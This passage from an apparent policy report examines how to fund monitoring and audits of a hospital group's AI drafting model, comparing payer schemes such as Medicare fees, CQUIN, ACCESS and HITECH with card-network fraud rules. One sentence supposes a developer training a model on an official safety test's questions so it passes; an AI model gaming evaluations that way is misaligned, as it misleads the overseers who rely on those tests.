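Even a level 1 audit costs more than the $250,000 a year that the hospital group would spend on monitoring, so no single deployer of its size is likely to buy one. A developer with 1,000 customers could spread the cost of a $300,000 audit across them, at $300 each. Large buyers could also refuse to buy unaudited models, which Brundage told Fortune might push developers to hire auditors. But the expense could deter a small developer from launching a product.

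The hospital group would still need to have its own application checked, but this check can be much smaller than an audit of the developer. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that some assurance providers use experts such as doctors to judge whether a system would perform reliably in their field. A clinician could, for example, repeat a random sample of the developer's tests on the group's own application.

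Confidentiality is a problem for both sides. A developer may fear that an assessor will leak its model or the details of its safeguards, and a hospital can't freely share patients' records. Companies considering a merger handle similar risks with "clean teams", whose members can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues also describe PySyft, software from OpenMined designed to let an assessor test a model while protecting each side's secrets. OpenMined has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside production. The hospital group can avoid part of the problem by using invented patient messages, though these may lack some of the mistakes and oddities of real ones.

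The shortage of assessors will take longer to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI safety assessment at specialised organisations. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had roughly 21 to 50 staff. Many other experts own shares in the developers they might assess. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other specialists with shares contribute if they disclose them. Lead auditors could also hire subcontractors for skills they lack and automate routine tests. If the law required audits before assessors had trained enough staff, it could encourage quick, superficial audits.

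Rechecking developers' evaluations would let these assessors oversee more evaluations than they could run themselves. If a recheck took as much work as a full assessment, a team that could complete 20 assessments a year could instead recheck 20 evaluations chosen at random from 100 that developers had run. The developers, who have better access, would still do most of the testing, but they would not know in advance which results the team would check.

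## How public payers attach conditions to payment

A public payer can bring in money from outside the deal between a developer and a deployer. A government that also counts patients' losses could pay the $150,000 a year that the hospital group needs to adopt the monitoring, and society would still gain $250,000 a year, minus the cost of raising the money and checking compliance.

What a government can do depends on whether it uses the AI itself or pays organisations that do. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, reimburses hospitals for treating its members. The hospitals choose the AI, so Medicare can influence them only through what it pays. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs its own hospitals, so when it buys an AI system it is the deployer and bargains directly with the developer over tests, data and monitoring.

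### A fee for each use

US payers began reimbursing hospitals and doctors for each use of certain AI tools in late 2020, according to *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Parikh and Helmchen, 2022). For example, the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reports a national Medicare rate of just over $1,000, starting in January 2026, for AI that analyses plaque in the coronary arteries.

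Such a fee rewards use, whether or not anyone checks the results. Suppose a payer gave the hospital group $1 for each message its model drafted, and the group sent 500,000 messages a year. It would collect $500,000 with or without monitoring, so the gap would still be $150,000. If monitoring held back 2% of the messages and the group couldn't bill for those, the gap would grow to $160,000.

A higher fee for monitored messages would work better, and an extra 30 cents per message would close the original gap. England's health service does something similar for treatments through its best practice tariff, which NHS England (2026) describes as a price difference between agreed best practice and usual care. But any fee per message gives the group a reason to send messages that nobody needs. Parikh and Helmchen warn that this danger is greater for AI than for older medical devices, because each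 additional use costs so little. The payer would have to keep cutting the fee as computing became cheaper.

Payment can also spread a tool that doesn't help patients. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) describes how software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found no gain in diagnostic accuracy. But payment doesn't guarantee wide use. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of insurance claims in which only two of the more than 500 AI devices cleared in the US had over 10,000 paid claims in four years.

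### Bonuses, withheld shares and penalties

A payer can use a bonus to pay directly for the work that monitoring creates. *Aligning incentives* (Li, Navathe and Zhang, 2025) suggests letting clinicians bill for the extra time they spend on problems that an AI tool flags. In the earlier example, staff time and false alarms made up $90,000 of the hospital group's cost, so a payer that covered them would reduce the gap to $60,000. The payer would then need to watch the number of alerts, because the group would no longer mind a system that raised too many.

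A payer can instead withhold part of the money a hospital already expects until the hospital meets a condition. England did this nationally through Commissioning for Quality and Innovation (CQUIN). Parikh and Helmchen say CQUIN withheld 2.5% of the payment for hospital treatment until the hospital achieved outcomes set in advance, and they suggest that payers could do the same for care that uses AI.

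If the hospital group had a $20 million contract, 2.5% would be $500,000, more than three times its adoption gap. However, CQUIN later shrank. HFMA, the body for health-service finance staff, reports in *Quality link in payment system here to stay* that it was worth 1.25% of the fixed part of the contract, split equally among a recommended maximum of five indicators. The table shows how much would depend on monitoring if it were one of those indicators and the whole $20 million were fixed.

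| Number of indicators | At 2.5% | At 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| 3 | $167,000 | $83,000 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

At the later rate, the scheme would close the $150,000 gap only if monitoring were the sole indicator. With five indicators, the group would give up $50,000 and go without monitoring.

The national CQUIN scheme no longer withholds money from hospitals. HFMA's *CQUIN clawback to be withdrawn in 2024/25* reported the proposal to stop taking money back, and NHS England's *2026/27 NHS Payment Scheme* (2026) confirms that the national scheme has been on hold since 2024/25. Hospitals now receive the 1.25% in their fixed payments regardless of their performance. A hospital and its local payer can still agree on a similar scheme.

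A withheld share leaves the hospital group worse off than a bonus of the same size. A $150,000 bonus covers the cost of the monitoring, so the group breaks even. If the payer withholds $150,000 instead, the group adopts the monitoring to recover money it used to get unconditionally, and ends up $150,000 a year worse off than before the scheme began. Withholding saves public money, but it also gives hospitals a reason to lobby against the scheme.

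Penalties can discourage monitoring if they depend on errors that the hospital finds itself. Suppose the group's model drafts 50 messages a year with a wrong dose, and staff discover and report 5 of them. Monitoring reduces the number to 25, but staff find 20 of those in its logs. At $10,000 for each reported error, the group's penalties would rise from $50,000 to $200,000 even though its patients were safer. A penalty for failing to monitor avoids this problem. Medicare's penalty for hospitals whose patients return too often also avoids it, because readmissions appear in Medicare's own records and a hospital can't reduce the penalty by looking less carefully. Jain and colleagues describe how an AI company could earn a share of what its product saves a hospital in such penalties.

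### Payment while evidence comes in

New tools often lack evidence from ordinary practice. A temporary payment can keep a tool in use while the payer finds out whether it works. *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI* (Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of payment as a bridge between a product's approval and its inclusion in normal rates.

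The main example is Medicare's new technology add-on payment, which raised a hospital's payment by up to $1,040 for a stroke case that involved Viz LVO, software that alerts staff to a blocked artery in the brain. One condition is that the technology add substantial cost. Amol Navathe, a former vice-chair of Medicare's advisory commission, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute, that this may encourage developers to set high prices and that the payment doesn't weigh clinical improvement against cost. A hospital therefore gets little extra for measuring how well the tool performs.

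Another Medicare scheme, Coverage with Evidence Development, does reward measurement. It pays for a promising but unproven service only for patients who take part in an approved trial or registry. Navathe says Medicare has used it infrequently because it is complex to administer and decisions are slow.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is trying a variation in which the reward is early access to customers. The FDA says its TEMPO pilot lets makers of certain digital health devices supply them for use in a new Medicare programme while collecting, monitoring and reporting data on how the devices perform in real use. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the pilot covers devices without full authorisation, the FDA expects the makers to use the data to apply for it, and use of the devices must follow any plan for reducing risks to patients.

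If a payer gave the hospital group $150,000 a year for three years, the group would stop monitoring when the payments ended, unless the payer renewed them or the cost of monitoring had fallen from $250,000 to $100,000. If renewal depended on good results, the group and the developer would also have a reason to report good results, the same conflict of interest that any seller has when evaluating its own product. The payer can reduce this conflict by making renewal depend on complete data, regardless of the results.

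### Medicare's payment for outcomes

TEMPO serves a new programme called ACCESS. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched ACCESS in July 2026 to pay for technology-supported care of chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The programme is voluntary and will last ten years, and participants don't have to use AI.

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the maximum payment for a patient's first year at between $180 and $420, depending on the condition. Medicare pays 80% of this and the patient pays 20%, though a participant can waive the patient's share. CMS pays half of Medicare's share in monthly instalments and withholds the other half until the year ends. If at least 50% of a participant's patients meet all their targets, the participant can receive the full amount. Below that level, the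 payment falls in proportion, so a participant with 40% of patients on target receives 80% of the full amount. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* caps this reduction at half the payment.

For a participant with 1,000 patients in the $360 category, which covers high blood pressure, Medicare's portion is $288,000. If an AI system gave five of those patients harmful advice and they all missed their targets as a result, the success rate would fall by half a percentage point. The participant would lose $2,880 if it was already below the 50% threshold, and nothing if it was comfortably above it. The payment gives participants a strong reason to test whether their AI lowers blood pressure, but almost no reason to look for rare and serious failures.

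As conditions of taking part, CMS requires each participant to appoint a physician as medical director and have a written patient safety plan for identifying, reporting and dealing with problems. CMS watches claims and clinical data for signs of excessive treatment and can remove a participant. It also requires quarterly measurements for a participant to keep billing, but doesn't use the values to set the payment, so participants have less reason to falsify them. The safety plan covers care in general, so a participant could comply while doing very little testing of its AI.

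Low payment rates make human oversight relatively expensive. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) calculates that the upfront payments can be as low as $7.50 per patient per month. Assuming a nurse costs $45 an hour, that covers ten minutes of the nurse's time. Caroline Pearson, who leads the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that assesses health technology, told Axios that the only way to succeed under ACCESS is to rely on technology instead of people. Some of the largest digital health companies have stayed out of ACCESS.

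Payers can also choose a target that does harm. Venkatesh and colleagues note that Medicare once based part of hospitals' payments on patients' pain scores, but stopped because of concerns that this encouraged doctors to prescribe too many opioids. Similarly, if a payer rewarded hospitals for having few AI alerts, they could respond by making their monitoring less sensitive.

### The health-record programme

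The best-measured precedent for paying hospitals to adopt software involves electronic health records, and Li and colleagues mention it as a model for AI payments. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, Medicare and Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) began paying hospitals and doctors in 2011 if they used a certified record system and met a list of conditions known as "meaningful use". From 2015, Medicare reduced the annual payment increases of hospitals that did not comply.

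CMS calculated a hospital's Medicare reward by taking $2 million plus $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th in a year, and multiplying the total by roughly the share of the hospital's inpatient days that Medicare covered. It paid the full amount in the first year, then three-quarters, half and a quarter of it in the next three years. A hospital with about 11,150 discharges and half its inpatient days covered by Medicare would have received $2 million in the first year and $5 million over the four years.

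Some hospitals, including psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, were not eligible for the HITECH payments. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) used them as a comparison group in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, which measured how many percentage points adoption rose each year before the payments began (2008–2010) and afterwards (2011–2015).

| Hospitals | Yearly rise before | Yearly rise after |
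|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Ineligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

Adoption sped up in both groups, but much more among the eligible hospitals. Adler-Milstein and Jha put the difference at 7.9 percentage points a year, which would add up to about 40 points over five years. The estimate assumes that adoption would have sped up equally in both groups without the programme. Eligible hospitals might have sped up more anyway, since they were already adopting faster and have different needs from psychiatric hospitals. The study also can't separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the penalties. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that a public payer can get hospitals to install software.

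It is much weaker evidence that they will use the software well. Under the first set of conditions, a hospital met the requirement for ordering medicines by computer if more than 30% of its patients on medication had at least one such order. It also had to test once whether its system could exchange clinical information with another provider, and even a failed test met this requirement. A hospital could meet both requirements even if doctors wrote most orders by hand and no record reached another clinic.

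*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen et al., 2020) analysed results from a simulation in which hospitals entered dangerous medication orders for invented patients to see whether their software gave a warning. The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, so after years of payments the systems still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. Hospitals took the test voluntarily, and those that didn't take it may have done worse.

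Suppliers also had a reason to cheat, because hospitals and doctors could collect the money only for certified products. In 2017, eClinicalWorks, a large supplier of record systems, agreed to pay $155 million to settle a US Department of Justice case. The government alleged that the company had programmed in only the drug codes that the certification test required, so its software could pass without handling the full set. An AI developer could do much the same by training a model on the questions in an official safety test.

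For AI monitoring, a payer could copy the simulation test instead of the original conditions. It could send the hospital group invented patient messages at random times, some of them designed to produce a draft with a wrong dose, and release the money only if staff stopped enough of those drafts. This would test the model, the monitoring and the nurses together.

### Proposals for clinical AI in 2026

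PHTI held a workshop in May 2026 with hospitals, insurers, developers, investors and federal agencies. Its subsequent report, *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), finds fault with all the usual ways of paying for care. Fees for each service would let AI inflate spending. Bonuses for quality and fixed payments per patient give better incentives, but these are still too weak, because a hospital has to pay for licences, training and new procedures long before it sees any return. Most hospitals also deal with several insurers, and few will redesign their work for one insurer's patients.

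Evidence supports some of this pessimism. In a survey of 276 healthcare organisations with contracts that reward them for controlling costs, only a third had adopted digital technology for opioid addiction, a common, high-priority chronic condition. PHTI uses this as a warning for AI, though the organisations may have had other reasons to hesitate over technology for addiction treatment.

Workshop participants wanted payment to start high enough to attract early users, then fall as use grows and evidence accumulates. They also wanted payers to withhold part of the money until results are available, and to compare those results with what patients would have received without the AI. A deployer would have to measure its system's performance to get the withheld money, so the plan would indirectly pay for some evaluation. PHTI adds that clinicians should be paid for supervising AI and checking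 its quality, which would pay for monitoring more directly. Developers and investors stood to gain from high starting rates, and PHTI doesn't attribute the proposals to individual participants.

Money is only part of the difficulty. An earlier report, PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), found that many health systems were uneasy about moving from some human involvement to little or none, and unsure who would be liable. Navathe wants the FDA or CMS to set a standard of clinical benefit that AI products must meet, and thinks Congress may need to give CMS new powers to take effectiveness into account.

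### How the form of payment affects human review

Human review is one of the main safeguards for medical AI, and how a payer funds it may affect how much review the rules require. Fooken and colleagues model a public or private payer that decides how widely to use AI and how many professional reviews to require. In the model, doctors and the practices that bill for them lobby over both decisions.

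Suppose a radiologist's practice makes $50 on each scan it reviews, after paying for the radiologist's time. If AI only measures features on the scan, the practice saves $25 and still bills for the review, so it supports the AI. Once the AI is good enough to report on the scan without a radiologist, the practice still saves the $25 but loses the $50, so it opposes the AI. In the model, better AI can therefore meet more resistance.

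If the practice can also influence the review rule, it will push for reviews that earn it money. The number of required reviews per case then exceeds the best number for patients by

t = θ / (λ × c)

θ is the practice's profit on a review, λ is the weight the payer gives patients relative to the practice, and c is how quickly patients lose out as the number of reviews moves away from the best level. With the invented values θ = $50, λ = 2 and c = $250, t is 0.1, or ten unnecessary reviews per hundred cases.

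If the payer instead pays a fixed amount per case, a review earns the practice nothing but still takes the radiologist's time. If that time costs $50, θ becomes −$50 and t becomes −0.1. The practice then lobbies for less review, and the rule requires ten fewer reviews per hundred cases than it should. By this logic, hospitals on fixed payments would be poor judges of how carefully a nurse should check an AI's drafts. So would ACCESS participants, except where missing an error also makes them miss an outcome target.

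One remedy is to let a body that doctors cannot influence set the review requirement. Patients in the model's main example do better this way unless the resulting opposition keeps AI from reaching too many of them. The paper has no data on lobbying, and it acknowledges that doctors may want reviews because they doubt the AI's accuracy. A payer could still check whether the people who ask for more or less human review would gain financially from the change.

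### When the government is the customer

A government that buys AI for its own staff can require testing and monitoring in the contract. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It required agencies to test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them afterwards, and stop using any that did not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer could waive them.

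The second memorandum, M-25-22, told agencies buying AI systems to seek contract terms that let them regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks, and to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. These terms give developers a reason to support testing by the customer, which a hospital that pays list prices can rarely demand. If a contract would earn a developer $2 million a year and providing the logs and access costs $300,000, the developer will agree. However, an agency that wants a system quickly can accept a superficial test, and neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

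The developer's own conditions can also cause conflict. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The department also moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

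The dispute was about permitted uses, not evaluations or monitoring. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at about the same time. OpenAI says it kept control of the safeguards around its models, supplied the models only through the cloud, and involved staff with security clearance. If that account is accurate, the department accepted safeguards run by one developer while rejecting another developer's limits on use.

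The US government is a risky buyer for a developer that wants to insist on safety conditions. A commercial customer that dislikes the developer's terms can usually only switch to another supplier, but the government could also put pressure on the developer's other customers. Other developers may respond to this risk by offering governments weaker conditions from the start.

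## The same deployment with and without a public payer

The hospital group's monitoring costs $250,000 a year and prevents $500,000 of expected harm. Whether anyone will pay for it depends on who would otherwise bear that harm. The hospital group and the developer each bear 20%, as before. Suppose private health insurers bear another 15%, because they pay to treat patients made ill by the wrong advice, and patients and their families bear the rest.

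| Who gains from the monitoring | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Hospital group | $100,000 |
| Developer | $100,000 |
| Private health insurers | $75,000 |
| Patients and their families | $225,000 |

### Raising the missing $150,000

In a market, the others who gain have to pay the $150,000 that the hospital group needs. The developer would pay up to $100,000 and the health insurers up to $75,000, which is enough in total. But if there are five insurers that gain $15,000 each, each would rather let the others pay. The deal can still go ahead if one of them refuses, but not if two do. Patients gain the most in total, but if there are 100,000 of them, each gains only $2.25 a year, and few will know that a model drafted their message.

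Investors gain from the monitoring only through the companies they own shares in. A fund with equal stakes in the hospital group, the developer and the insurers would take 55% of the harm into account, enough to make the monitoring worthwhile for the fund. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that the largest funds own shares in nearly every large company. They want these funds to ask each company who can stop its AI systems and who checks them. But a fund would have to persuade the hospital group's managers to accept a loss for the benefit of other companies, and many hospitals have no shareholders.

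A public payer can count the $225,000 benefit to patients and pay the whole $150,000. Suppose that raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, and that checking each hospital group costs $20,000. Society then gains $185,000 from each group that adopts because of the payment, and loses $65,000 on each group that would have adopted anyway. The scheme is worthwhile if at least 26% of recipients adopt because of it. A developer offering the same discount would need six out of seven recipients to adopt because of it, since the developer loses every dollar it gives away, whereas for society most of the payment is only a transfer.

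### Six points of comparison

| | Market | Public payer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts? | Harm that falls on the parties to the deal | Harm to patients and others as well, if the payer's legal powers allow it |
| Who can observe adoption? | The developer sees settings and alerts, but not what nurses do | The payer sees neither directly, but can demand records and send inspectors |
| Can deployers switch to a laxer supplier? | Yes, or run an open-weight model | Switching doesn't help if the condition covers every model, though a deployer can refuse the money |
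| Who bears the cost? | The developer, or all its customers through higher prices | Taxpayers, or deployers if the payer withholds money |
| How fast do conditions change? | Often within months | Often over years |
| How do companies game it? | Easy tests, loosened filters and threats to leave | Compliance on paper, exaggerated costs and lobbying |

A public payer's greatest advantage is that it can require monitoring from every deployer it funds. If only one hospital group in a city pays for monitoring, it has higher costs than its competitors, but if all of them must monitor to receive public money, none gains an advantage by skipping it. However, a private clinic that receives no public money can ignore the requirement.

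### What competition does better

Competition can reduce the cost of monitoring. After businesses objected to data retention, OpenAI and Anthropic both developed monitoring that leaves records with the customer. If rival services brought the hospital group's total cost down to $100,000, the group would break even without a reward. A public payer that promised to cover any remaining gap would weaken this competitive pressure, because the group would have less reason to look for a cheaper service.

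Private deals can also be tailored to each customer. Suppose monitoring costs three otherwise identical hospital groups $180,000, $250,000 and $350,000, and they need rewards of $80,000, $150,000 and $250,000 to adopt it. A flat public payment of $150,000 gives the first group $70,000 more than it needs and fails to persuade the third, where monitoring would still prevent more harm than it costs. A flat payment of $250,000 persuades all three but costs $750,000. Separate deals could persuade them for $480,000. However, each group has a reason to exaggerate its costs, and a developer will offer these deals only if it gains enough from them.

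### Whether buyers reward good governance

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that competition for cautious buyers could start a "race to the top". Hospitals, banks and ministries have to defend their decisions to patients, regulators and parliaments. They can more easily justify buying from a developer that can show who checked its system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome, so that developer should sell more.

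The paper concedes that this happens only if buyers, insurers and owners ask these questions and act on the answers. Otherwise, the first developer to improve its governance pays for it and gets nothing in return. The paper has no data on purchases, and three of its authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

The evidence from buyers so far is mixed. Customers accepted OpenAI's vetting for Daybreak, but they got more capable tools in return. Anthropic lost sales because of its data retention rule for Fable 5.

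Buyers would also need evidence they can check. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each answer to include a named decision-maker, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested one, the developer should say so. Such answers would help a hospital judge whether anyone could halt a dangerous release, but not how many wrong doses the monitoring catches. To judge that, the hospital would need detection and false-alarm rates on messages like its own. An assessor the developers don't choose would have to run the same test on rival models, and the hospital would need to know that it was buying the version the assessor tested.

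Even perfect information would not close the adoption gap. The hospital group could identify the best monitoring but would still value it at only $100,000 a year. Good governance would have to bring in enough business to make up the other $150,000. If each additional patient brought $500 of profit, the monitoring would have to attract 300 more patients a year. The race to the top is more plausible for a bank whose regulator asks how it chose its model, but in that case public supervision provides part of the incentive.

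### How public payers fail

Public rules can take years to put in place. IDx-DR, an AI system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review, received FDA authorisation in April 2018. It got a billing code in May 2019, but Medicare's national payment rate did not start until January 2022, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a payment rule that named the tests for Fable 5 would have been two versions out of date by November. Private conditions can change faster, but this also means a developer can loosen them quickly.

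Political pressure tends to favour deployers over patients, because hospitals have a strong reason to lobby against a withheld payment while each patient in the example has only $2.25 a year at stake. A new government can also change the payer's priorities, and a developer that built its service around the previous conditions may lose its market.

A payer may also end up paying for compliance that exists only on paper, as when a failed test was enough to satisfy one of the US health-record conditions. Suppose that handling alerts costs the hospital group $120,000 instead of $90,000, and that the monitoring fee makes up the other $130,000 of its $250,000 cost. A group that takes the $150,000 public payment and ignores every alert then makes $20,000, while one that does the work only breaks even.

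Finally, public money can entrench one developer's tools. If a payer covers the gap only for a named product, its developer can raise the fee by $50,000, and the payer's bill rises from $150,000 to $200,000. A rival with a cheaper service gets no customers until the payer covers that service too. Medicare's add-on payments apply to particular technologies, such as Viz LVO, whereas the billing code used for IDx-DR describes a type of eye examination, which leaves more room for competitors.

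### How card networks moved fraud losses to merchants

Private bodies sometimes set conditions for a whole market, much as a public payer does. Visa, Mastercard and the other US card networks did this to replace magnetic stripes with chips. A criminal can copy a stripe on to a counterfeit card, but a chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless. Governments required or led the change in some other countries, while the US networks pursued it by changing who paid for fraud.

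Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss from fraud in shops. The networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that the loss would then move to any merchant that could not read a chip card. This is how the rule worked for counterfeit cards:

| | Merchant has a working chip terminal | Merchant has no working chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank issued a chip card | Bank pays | Merchant pays |
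| Bank issued a card without a chip | Bank pays | Bank pays |

When a customer reported a fraudulent purchase, the bank could recover the money from the merchant's account through a chargeback, so the card networks didn't need inspectors. As banks issued more chip cards, merchants with old terminals could lose more money.

*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compared a year of data from before the change with the year after it, and found that merchants' fraud losses on in-person purchases without a PIN rose sixfold. After the change, merchants lost just over 9 cents per $100 of stripe purchases and 0.02 cents per $100 of chip purchases. A shop with $1 million a year in such stripe sales could therefore save about $900 a year with a chip terminal. Some businesses judged that their exposure to fraud was smaller than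 the cost of upgrading, according to eWeek's *Retail, Certification Delays Slow Chip-Card Changeover*.

Adoption still rose quickly. After a year, 36% of US storefronts accepted chip cards (Visa, 2016), and by June 2019, 80% did (Visa, 2019). According to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, chip purchases rose from under 5% of in-person card transactions, excluding prepaid cards, in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. There was no comparison group without the rule, and some merchants would have upgraded anyway. But the rule probably explains much of the change, because merchants' losses rose sharply.

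The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa reported that the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 62% across all US merchants between September 2015 and March 2019, and by 87% at those that had completed the upgrade. The Kansas City Fed looked at debit cards over a longer period and found that, on the networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person purchases in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but was back at 9.1 cents in 2021. On the smaller networks, which traditionally ask for a PIN, it fell from 3.2 to 1.7 cents over the whole period. Visa's figures also cover credit cards and stop in 2019, so both sets of results can be right.

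One possible reason for the rebound is that criminals copied stripes onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that the terminal read the stripe instead. The chip also didn't stop thieves from using stolen cards. Many other countries required a PIN as well, but the large US networks did not, and their rate of debit fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021.

Some fraud also moved to places outside the rule. Petrol stations had about five more years to upgrade, and their fraud chargebacks rose during the first year. Hayashi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that criminals were working harder to exploit the stripe while they could. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) estimated in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* that in-person fraud across the card market fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Remote fraud, which includes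 online purchases, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud increased.

The chips probably did not cause all of that rise. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip*, found that remote fraud surged in many other countries after they adopted chips, but that the US debit rate rose only gradually. On the large networks, that rate rose by 2.6 cents per $100 in the two years before the rule and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. Online shopping was also growing fast, which would have increased the amount of fraud even if the fraud rate had stayed constant.

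The rule also moved losses away from banks, which was its other aim. By 2021, merchants were losing 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person debit purchases on the large networks, and banks were losing 4.3 cents. Some smaller merchants had bought terminals in time but had to pay for fraud while they waited for certification. Visa responded within a year by stopping chargebacks for counterfeit purchases under $25, a faster correction than most public payers could make.

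Merchants alleged in a lawsuit that the networks had broken antitrust law by acting together. Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Ink $200 Million Deal in Charge-Liability Suit* (2025) reported a proposed settlement that brought the total from four networks to $231.7 million. The court had not decided whether the networks had broken any law, according to Digital Transactions, a trade publication.

### Private insurers and Medicare's rate

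A public payer can also influence private ones without any formal agreement. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that US commercial insurers consider Medicare's rate, among other factors, and often set their own payments at a percentage above it. Medicare set a rate of $45 to $64 per examination for IDx-DR. The paper doesn't report what any commercial insurer paid for IDx-DR, so it is weak evidence of how closely insurers followed Medicare's rate. Its lead author also created the system and had a financial interest in insurers paying for it.

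A conditional public payment would close more of the gap if private insurers followed it. Suppose Medicare covers half of the hospital group's patients and pays a monitoring supplement that comes to $75,000 a year, which is half of the gap. If private insurers paid the same for the other half of the patients, the group would receive the full $150,000. The five insurers would also no longer each be waiting for the others to pay. But private insurers would copy any faults in the public rate too. The rate for IDx-DR, for example, pays for each examination but not for a clinic's checks on the results.

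### What a private body needs

If someone could apply the card networks' rule to the hospital group, the group would adopt monitoring. Under that rule, a deployer that declined monitoring would have to pay the developer's share of any harm as well as its own. The group would then expect to lose 2% × $20 million = $400,000 a year without monitoring, and 1% × $10 million = $100,000 with it. Monitoring would save the group $300,000, which is more than its $250,000 cost.

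But the group would still be $150,000 a year worse off than before the rule existed, and would have a good reason to move to a developer without such a rule. A private body therefore needs to control something that deployers cannot easily do without. Card networks have this control because few shops could afford to refuse all the major cards. A cloud company that sells several developers' models could apply one rule to all of them, but the group could move to another cloud or run an open-weight model itself. Liability insurers would have more power if hospitals could not operate without cover and every insurer set the same condition. But insurers that agreed on the condition among themselves could face an antitrust lawsuit like the one against the card networks.

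The body also needs a common standard that works with many suppliers' products. Visa and Mastercard held rights to the chip technology, which could have given them an advantage over smaller US debit networks. A federal rule already required every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks. After a long dispute, Visa and Mastercard began licensing the necessary technology to the smaller networks for free in 2014. A monitoring standard owned by one AI developer could cause the same problem and might need similar public intervention.

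Compliance must also be visible. Every card payment leaves a record of whether the terminal read the chip or the stripe, but a monitoring log doesn't show whether a nurse read a draft carefully. A private body would therefore need to run random tests with invented messages, as a public payer could.

Lastly, US law and the card networks' own rules already protected most cardholders from fraud losses, so banks were paying for the fraud and the networks only had to choose who would pay instead. In the hospital example, patients bear $225,000 of the expected harm that monitoring would prevent, and no company pays for it. A private rule can shift losses between the hospital and the developer, but it cannot make either of them count the patients' losses unless the law first requires someone to pay for them.
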